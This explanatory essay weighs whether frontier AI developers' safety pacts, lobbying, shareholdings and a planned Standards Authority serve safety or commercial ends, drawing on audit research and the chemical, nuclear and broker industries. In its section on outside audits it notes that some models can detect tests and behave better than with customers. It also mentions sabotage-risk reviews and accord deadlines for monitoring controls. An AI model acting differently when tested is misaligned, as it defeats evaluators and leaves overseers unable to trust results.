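Both decisions also have a commercial explanation. A model that does badly in internal tests might harm customers and bring lawsuits, so a firm that cared only about profit might hold it back too. A six-week delay costs much less if the company can use its computers for other work. Both decisions also came while legislators were considering tougher rules. Internal records could help separate the two explanations if they show what the company expected the delay to cost, whether its commercial staff had opposed it,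 and how it used its computers in the meantime.

Sam Altman announced another apparent sacrifice in September. Berkowitz reports that he ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. A listing might have raised a huge amount of money. But staying private also lets a company avoid publishing detailed accounts and answering to new shareholders, and postponing a share sale doesn't slow the development of any model.

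David Sacks proposed his own test on 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A long voluntary slowdown would be strong evidence of sincerity, but a refusal would prove little, because a sincere firm might refuse if it expected to lose its customers without making anyone safer. If the two companies had agreed with each other to slow down, they would also have strengthened the subscribers' lawsuit, which was filed six days later.

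In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right in its safety policy, subject to several conditions, to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Such a clause would appeal to a company looking for an excuse to race, but also to a sincere one that thought its restraint would achieve nothing once a rival had released a similar model. The clause is therefore weak evidence of motive, but good evidence that OpenAI didn't expect to hold back indefinitely on its own.

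### Positions on binding law

Several leading developers now ask for binding rules, but the timing makes this weaker evidence of a safety purpose. When their leaders endorsed slower development in September 2026, the midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz reports that legislators were pressing to stay in session to act on AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced models illegal. A developer that only wanted to protect its profits might well have asked for a milder law than that.

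The developers' responses to specific laws in 2025 are better evidence. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law. Regulatory capture wouldn't explain why a company would support a law that burdens it more than its smaller competitors. But Anthropic's endorsement noted that it already followed the main practices the bill required, so the company improved its reputation without having to change much.

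OpenAI wrote to California's governor in August 2025. It asked the state to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued for consistent rules instead of different laws in each state, which is a reasonable aim for a company that sells the same model everywhere. Granting the request would also have let OpenAI satisfy a new state law with promises it had made elsewhere.

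Independent experts drafted the European code, so it is a fair test of whether developers accept rules they didn't write. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. But a company could sign for purely practical reasons, because the code also gave signatories an easier way to show that they were following a law that already applied to them. Meta's refusal doesn't prove bad faith either, because the company has consistently objected to outside control of its models.

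Greg Brockman's record is harder to interpret. In 2025 he helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI, but in November 2026 he argued for shared limits on AI. He may have changed his mind as models became more capable, and the group says it wants a single national framework. Someone who suspects a commercial motive would point out that such a framework can replace tougher state laws. His donations were personal, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than the company's own lobbying would be.

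Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to Anthropic's most valuable future models, which supports the safety explanation. The commercial effect depends on who else would have to wait. Smaller developers could use the time to catch up if the rule covered only the most capable models, but it would protect the leaders if it also covered models well behind the frontier.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned that established developers might lobby to keep others out. Their analysis of incentives is useful, but it can't establish what any developer intended in 2026. Draft amendments would be much better evidence of intent. A developer that asked Congress to add an expiry date to the Banks–Schiff bill would be giving something up, while one that asked Congress to remove the duty to notify the government of delays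 would be freeing itself from scrutiny.

There is less evidence about whether developers end restrictions when the danger ends. Anthropic widened access to Project Glasswing within months, but we would expect that whether the purpose was safety or commercial, because secrecy protects less once attackers can get similar models, and exclusive access loses value once customers have alternatives. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has not yet published any rules that an outsider could check against the table.

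### When members own shares in one another

Some members of the Frontier Model Forum also profit from each other's success. Besides its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, Microsoft has a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and rights to its intellectual property until 2032, according to the newsletter aicentral. It also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI in the same quarter. These are paper gains, not cash, and the exact figures are in the companies' financial filings.

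The two-firm example roughly shows how such a stake changes a firm's choices. Suppose A owns 27% of B and counts 27% of B's profit as its own. If B slows down, A earns 7 by racing. If A slows down too, it earns 5 plus 27% of 5, or 6.35. A still prefers to race, but it now gains only 0.65 by breaking a pact, instead of the 2 it would gain without the stake. A would have to own more than 40% of B to prefer slowing down without a pact.

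A stake of this size therefore makes a pact easier to keep, but the pact is still needed. B's temptation to cheat is unchanged because it owns none of A. The calculation also omits the computing power that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to AI developers. A slowdown could reduce those sales, so an investor might lose more as a supplier than it gained as a shareholder.

On a commercial reading, shareholdings align the members' interests without any formal agreement, as aicentral argues. On a safety reading, they give a company something to lose if its rival's model causes a disaster. Vipra and Korinek similarly suggest that producers in a market with few competitors may take better account of safety risks because they feel less pressure to release products quickly, but they warn that such concentration can also bring higher prices and more regulatory capture.

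Shareholdings are better evidence of what members could gain than of why they formed a group. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, before the Forum existed, and a company can own part of a rival while sincerely worrying about its models. Large technology companies also have stakes in some of the critics. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce as investors in Cohere, and Google, Amazon and Nvidia among the investors in Hugging Face. Investors' interests may affect what these critics say about closed groups, as they may affect what members say.

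The most useful evidence would be a decision in which a shareholder's interests conflicted with the group's stated purpose. If Microsoft's representative voted for a rule that delayed OpenAI's best product, that would be evidence of a safety purpose. If Microsoft voted to exempt that product but apply the rule to everyone else's, there would be much more reason to suspect that its shareholding in OpenAI had influenced the vote.

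### Motive and effect

A sincere group can still do harm. In the two-firm example, suppose both firms believe that the chance of disaster is 1%, but it is actually zero. They sign the pact to protect the public, but it costs the public $10 billion. If two selfish firms sign the same pact when the chance is 1%, the public has an expected gain of $40 billion, even though neither firm cares about that gain.

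Self-interest has improved car safety. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the results. Insurers save money when fewer people get hurt, and carmakers have redesigned their vehicles to do better in the institute's tests, including tests that the law doesn't require. No one has to establish that the insurers mean well for this to work. But the insurers don't make the cars being tested, whereas the members of a frontier AI consortium would often be judging their own products.

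The diesel case shows a different gap between motive and effect. If Volkswagen's account is right, the carmakers discussed limiting their products but then sold cars with much bigger tanks, so an investigator could find a bad purpose but little harm. Conversely, a group with excellent motives might write a test so expensive that a safe small developer has to leave the market.

As aicentral points out, a court applying the rule of reason can examine the effects on competition without first deciding that a safety rationale is insincere. A regulator can usually do the same. Studying the effects doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, though it may require data that only the members have.

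Knowing a group's motive still helps predict what it will do when safety costs money. Members with a commercial purpose will probably follow a rule while it protects their sales and look for exceptions when it threatens those sales. This is most worrying where outsiders can't see the effects, such as when a member must decide whether to report a failed test of a model nobody outside the company knows about.

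## Accountability mechanisms and what each can prove

Accountability mechanisms, such as audits, independent boards and appeals, let outsiders check or punish a group's conduct. They can make a failed test harder to hide, and a group also reveals something about itself when it accepts or refuses such a mechanism.

### When a mechanism is informative

A mechanism is informative if a group that serves safety would lose little by accepting it and a group that doesn't would lose a lot. Suppose an outside audit costs any group $5 million a year. That is the only cost to a group that applies its rules fairly. If a group bends its rules for its members, the auditor would catch it and its members would also lose $100 million in sales. Suppose also that a regulator will leave a group alone if it accepts the audit, and that the members value this at $50 million. The fair group will accept the audit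 and the unfair one will refuse, so outsiders can tell them apart before the audit begins.

If the members value being left alone at $200 million, both groups will accept the audit, so outsiders can't infer a group's motive from its acceptance. The audit is still worth having because it stops the unfair group from bending its rules.

Even a sincere group would reject some accountability mechanisms. For example, it would refuse a requirement to publish every jailbreak as soon as a member found it, because attackers would use them, so its refusal would not be evidence of bad faith. A mission statement doesn't help distinguish sincere groups from insincere ones either, because both can easily write one.

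### Boards, published votes and expiry dates

If people from outside the industry hold most of a board's votes, the group's members can't pass a rule that suits only themselves. A group that wants good rules loses little by giving outsiders a majority, though it may have to explain technical matters to them at length. The Frontier Model Forum hasn't done this, and its directors all work for its members.

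An independent majority can be weaker than it looks. Suppose a board has five outsiders and four directors from member firms, and needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to change its entry rule. The four insiders can then block any change by voting together. Members also keep considerable control if they choose the outsiders, can dismiss them or can cut the group's budget.

A board's formal power may not be enough in a crisis. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then lost their seats. Independent directors of a consortium would face similar pressure if its members could leave.

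A group can also publish its rules, each member's vote and the reasons for any dissent. A published dissent is valuable because it comes from somebody who knows the subject and heard the arguments. If a small developer objects that a test costs too much and adds little safety, a regulator knows what to investigate. The group can withhold anything that would help an attacker, so members with good reasons for their votes lose little by publishing them. But members can settle their differences privately before a unanimous vote, or adopt a rule so vague, such as one requiring "appropriate testing", that nobody needs to dissent.

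A restriction with an expiry date lapses unless somebody justifies it again. Members can produce new evidence if the danger is still real, but they need a new excuse if they mainly wanted to protect their sales. Groups usually evade expiry dates by renewing restrictions routinely, so the group should have to publish new evidence each time, and the firms that profit from the restriction should not have the deciding votes. Even in a sincere group, a useful safeguard may lapse while people argue about renewing it.

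### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside testers get a nearly finished model for a few weeks. An embedded evaluator could also see earlier versions, failed tests and staff arguments about what to report. In September, Anthropic pledged what a post quoted by ETV Bharat calls "permanent, employee-level access", and OpenAI matched the pledge. For an honest developer, keeping such a promise carries some security risk and takes up employees' time. A developer that hides failed tests also risks exposure, so this access is probably the most informative thing a single firm can offer.

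Promising access was much easier than providing it will be. It is uncertain how far either company had carried out its promise by early December. To judge that, an outsider would need to know who the evaluators are, which projects they can see, who can remove them and what they may publish without the company's permission. Both companies could publish all of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

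The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, offers a demanding standard for comparison. It stations at least two of its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The government pays them, they can enter the plant unannounced, and the agency normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An evaluator whom an AI developer pays and can dismiss is much less free to report findings the developer dislikes.

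A developer can evade an embedded evaluator without breaking its promise. It can give sensitive work to a team the evaluator doesn't know about, supply more records than anyone could read, or bind the evaluator to secrecy. An evaluator who finds a serious failure but can't tell anyone outside does little for the public, although the company may still fix the problem. A reasonable contract would let the company withhold specific dangerous details and let the evaluator say whether those details would change the conclusion. Public disagreement is possible. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models and published its own criticisms.

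Evaluators also create a competition problem, because someone who works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic could accidentally tell one company about the other's release plans. Evaluators should have to keep commercial plans secret even if they are free to publish safety findings, and an organisation that serves two rivals should send different people to each.

### Outside audits

An auditor visits at set times and checks a company's records and models against a standard. How reliable an audit is depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it.

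At about half of 473 factories, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited went on to reduce their pollution. The factories were also chosen at random, so this is strong evidence that the terms of an auditor's employment affect what the auditor reports.

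A consortium could easily copy the central fund, but random assignment would be less effective in AI, because if only four organisations can test a frontier model competently, each will expect to work for the same developers again. Measuring whether a model would deceive its users is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Some models can detect tests and may then behave better than they would with a customer, so repeating a test doesn't necessarily catch a false result.

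An honest audit can show that a developer met a particular standard on a particular date, but not that the standard was high enough. A developer can exploit this by choosing a narrow standard, or by giving the auditor a safer version of the model than the one it uses internally.

### Penalties and the deterrence sum

Suppose breaking a rule earns a member $100 million, and the group catches one violation in five. The expected penalty is a fifth of the fine, so the fine deters the member only if it exceeds $500 million. If the member must also give up the $100 million when caught, it keeps the money four times in five, so its expected gain falls to $80 million and a fine above $400 million is enough.

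Better detection greatly reduces the fine a group needs to deter violations. If evaluators inside the company could catch half of all violations, a fine of just over $200 million would deter the member even if it kept its gains from the violation. For a private group, finding more violations is probably easier than collecting half a billion dollars.

The table compares several bodies with the $500 million target.

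| Who would punish | Strongest known penalty | Could it cost a firm more than $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Loss of membership | Only if membership were worth that much |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Unknown |
| FINRA, for US brokers | Expulsion, as well as fines | Yes, because a broker can't serve the public without membership |
| California, under SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | Only if there were more than 500 violations |
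| European Union, under the AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | Yes, if annual revenue exceeds about $16.7 billion |

FINRA's largest fines are far below the target. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, then a record. Firms fear FINRA because it can expel them, and the law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to be members. An AI developer that left a voluntary consortium could keep selling the same models. If it valued membership at $50 million, it would leave rather than pay a larger fine, so the group could not collect more than that. If the group expelled a reckless developer, it would also no longer be able to see what that developer was doing.

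Members could get around this by each depositing $600 million with an independent trustee in advance. A member that broke the rule in the example would then expect to lose $120 million, more than the $100 million it stood to earn. A member that kept the rules would get its deposit back with interest. If its own projects would have earned 5 percentage points more than the deposit did, it would forgo $30 million a year. A leading developer could afford that considerable sum, and its willingness to pay it would be some evidence that it intended to keep the rules.

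The deposit would have to scale with revenue, or it would keep out every startup. A deposit to guarantee that members report dangerous incidents would be fairly easy to defend under antitrust law, but a court would probably see one that backs a cap on compute as evidence of a cartel.

### Appeals and whistleblowers

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) arose after the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two competing Texas brokers that weren't members. The brokers asked why, and the exchange refused to tell them. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law. No agency had the power to review the decision, and without a hearing nobody could tell whether there was a good reason for it.

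Later decisions, including *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, made clear that a missing hearing isn't illegal by itself, but an appeal is still a good test of a closed consortium. An excluded developer should get written reasons and a decision from people who don't work for its competitors. Appeals would make it much harder for a group to use its entry rule to exclude competitors, while a group with a fair rule should win most cases and will lose little by allowing them.

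An appeal needs a deadline, because one that takes nine months may be useless to a developer whose model will be out of date in six. It should also cover what a member receives as well as whether a developer can join, because the group can admit a developer on inferior terms, such as letting it attend meetings but not see warnings.

Employees can reveal things that an auditor doesn't know to ask about. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. But it mainly protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing those risks, so a salesperson or outside contractor who hears about a dangerous failure may have less protection. A consortium could protect anyone who works for a member, and have their reports go to its independent directors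 instead of their own managers.

Companies can undermine such protection through contracts. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from these terms. A consortium could require its members to publish their standard exit agreements. Members with harmless agreements would lose nothing by doing so. Even then, a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel.

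### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Two older industries show what can happen when companies in a dangerous business try to regulate themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded by requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care and promise to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and other matters. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties.

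King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that had not joined. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 American chemical plants were legally required to report to the federal government. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

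Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that dirtier firms could hide behind the programme's good name because it didn't punish members that ignored its codes. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that the programme slowed its members' improvement. It is strong evidence that membership of such a programme was a poor sign of good conduct.

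Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both published in 2013, tried to correct for the kinds of company that joined. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that participation cut the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds.

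One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, an AI consortium without penalties might be quite good at preventing failures that embarrass its members or drive away their customers. It would be less reliable where strangers suffer most of the harm, such as in a cyberattack on a hospital that doesn't use the member's products.

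Responsible Care resembles today's AI groups. Its members competed with one another, joining improved their reputations, and outsiders could not easily see what each company did. However, the study depended on emissions reports that chemical plants had to file whether or not they joined. Nobody could do a similar study of the Frontier Model Forum today, because developers don't publish comparable figures on dangerous incidents.

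### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends about two weeks examining each plant. The team watches people work and checks equipment, and INPO then rates the plant.

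INPO doesn't publish its ratings, but it discusses them in front of the companies' chief executives, so one whose plant does badly has to sit among competitors and neighbours who know about it. The industry's own insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. If these pressures fail, the NRC can shut down a reactor.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study based on interviews and industry documents, the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that this peer pressure had helped transform how the industry managed safety, but that it relied on fear of the NRC. His example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had privately criticised for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the owner's board of directors that the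 company's management was failing, and its two most senior executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the NRC also introduced stricter rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. INPO and NRC inspections also missed serious problems, including at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's lid.

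Rees's title refers to the belief that one bad accident could close every reactor in the country. Leading AI developers may share a similar interest, since a disaster caused by one model could bring harsh restrictions on all of them. But a smaller failure may send customers to a competitor. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so a company would not lose customers by showing another how it ran its plant. AI developers that did the same would reveal much of what they compete on.

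Frontier models also change much faster than reactors, so an inspector's experience becomes outdated sooner. And AI developers lack the outside pressure that made INPO work. No American agency licenses frontier models, and no insurer can keep an unsafe one off the market by refusing to cover it. A consortium could adopt INPO's inspections within a year or so, but only Congress could give a regulator the power to shut a member down.

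### FINRA and the Hassabis proposal

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA and backed by the US government. He proposed this instead of a new federal agency, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial site 金融界. ETV Bharat says he thought it could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The National reports that he gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind.

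FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects brokers and punishes those that break the rules. People from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on its board. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment and must approve most changes before they take effect.

A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to a panel within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges worried about a private body using power over an industry without government control. If Congress required AI developers to join a standards body, the same objection would probably apply.

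Supervision by an agency makes it harder for a group to favour its members, because officials can reject its rules and reverse its punishments. It doesn't guarantee that the group or the agency is competent. FINRA and the SEC both missed warnings about the investment frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. Officials may also depend on the industry for information, or hope to work in it later. These problems would be worse at an AI agency, because the companies it supervised could offer its best technical staff far higher pay.

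### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be organized like FINRA but without a government supervisor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are going ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had begun discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September. One aggregator reported that the Authority had launched in October, but no established news outlet seems to have confirmed this, so it is safer to treat the Authority as a plan.

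According to the most detailed public account, which 李 relays from The Information, the Authority would handle standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and would also work out what each developer's voluntary promises require in practice. For example, it might turn a promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" into a list of tests that the developer must complete by a set date, which would make the promise much easier to check.

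The companies haven't decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some people in the working group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. A private body could add staff and computing power. But if it replaced the federal testers, the government would lose its own way to check the Authority's tests.

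The Authority would also decide which models are capable enough to need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers don't expect to face its first assessments, though they could later if their models crossed the threshold. This counts somewhat in the founders' favour, because it suggests they would begin with their own products. But the founders would have a large influence over when their competitors' models had to be assessed, and the membership rules are still undecided.

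The people under discussion for senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar, former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. The working group has also considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as scientific advisers. Some of these people may not know much about the plan, since the group hadn't approached all of them by late September.

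Barnes and Christiano have expertise a purely political board would lack, but both would have conflicts of interest. Barnes's organisation, METR, would be an obvious candidate for certification as an auditor, so she could be advising the body that decides whether it qualifies. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to one of the companies the Authority would assess, and also advises the federal testing centre. The Authority could largely address these conflicts by making advisers publish their interests and stay out of decisions that affect them.

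The table compares FINRA with what the three companies have reportedly planned.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Do firms have to join? | Yes, if they trade securities for the public | Undecided |
| Who controls the board? | A majority from outside the industry | Not announced |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Not announced |
| Who reviews its rules? | The SEC | No government body |
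| How can it punish a firm? | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |

The Authority's independence could depend on how it is funded. If the three founders each paid a third of its budget, any one of them could threaten to withdraw its share after an unwelcome finding. They could reduce that risk by committing the money for five years and giving up the right to withdraw it.

Blaming only the companies for the missing supervisor would be unfair. 李 also reports that the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. An earlier draft order for a public-private body had stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI regulation. But Stan reports that enforcement powers haven't been set out. The founders could fix that without anyone's permission. For instance, they could sign contracts that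 let the Authority publish a failed test even if the developer objected, and a developer that expected to behave well would have little reason to refuse.

### The White House accord and the Dumfries House principles

Neither the White House Accord of September 2026 nor the Dumfries House principles of December is legally enforceable, but the accord is now much easier to check. On 3 December officials met the six signatories to agree on deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, lists the main ones:

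- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same date, the companies should announce how they will introduce controls to monitor their models' alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend) and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
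- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet and review its compliance.

A journalist can ask each company in January for its auditor's name. A company without an auditor will have missed a public deadline, which is easier to check than a promise to be responsible. But the companies apparently hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment, and the published terms don't entitle the public to read what the auditors find. A company could meet every deadline by appointing a friendly auditor with a narrow task.

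All six signatories accepted these terms, including Meta, which opposes joint oversight of its models. This suggests that the terms demand little of companies, so signing is weak evidence of a company's purpose. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety and security since 2024, so the fourth commitment may require almost nothing new from it. The accord has no penalties of its own. If a company lied to customers about its compliance, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception, but it would be punishing the lie, not the missing safeguard.

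The Dumfries House principles commit companies to even less. The Ditchley Foundation, a British international relations charity, developed them through confidential discussions after King Charles III met AI leaders in September. About 60 people from the technology industry attended that meeting, according to *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа за по-добро регулиране*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's version of an AFP story. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the aim as setting out values and limits against which people can judge their choices.

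Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says that they "put their names to" them. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that none has formally signed. It adds that royal sources see the companies' help with drafting and attendance at the launch as signs of voluntary support. Both are minor outlets. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement calls the companies participants and contributors, which is safer than calling them signatories.

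Most of the ten principles are broad, such as that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", but a few are more specific. Under these, decisions to kill or convict someone should stay with humans. According to Thesis9, the principles also call for a way for people to challenge major health or justice decisions before a human if AI played a part in them. Developers and the organisations that use their models should share responsibility for harms they could have foreseen. The principles also call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems.

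A company can endorse these principles without changing a product, and nobody checks compliance. Critics could still quote the principles to embarrass a company that helped write them and then lobbied against any liability for foreseeable harm. Thesis9 makes a similar point about companies that remove human appeals. In either case, critics would first have to find out what the company did.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair from January. He hopes world leaders will ratify a global AI agreement at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV.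 The companies have until then to show what they will do without such an agreement, and several of the most informative steps, such as publishing their evaluators' contracts, need no new law.
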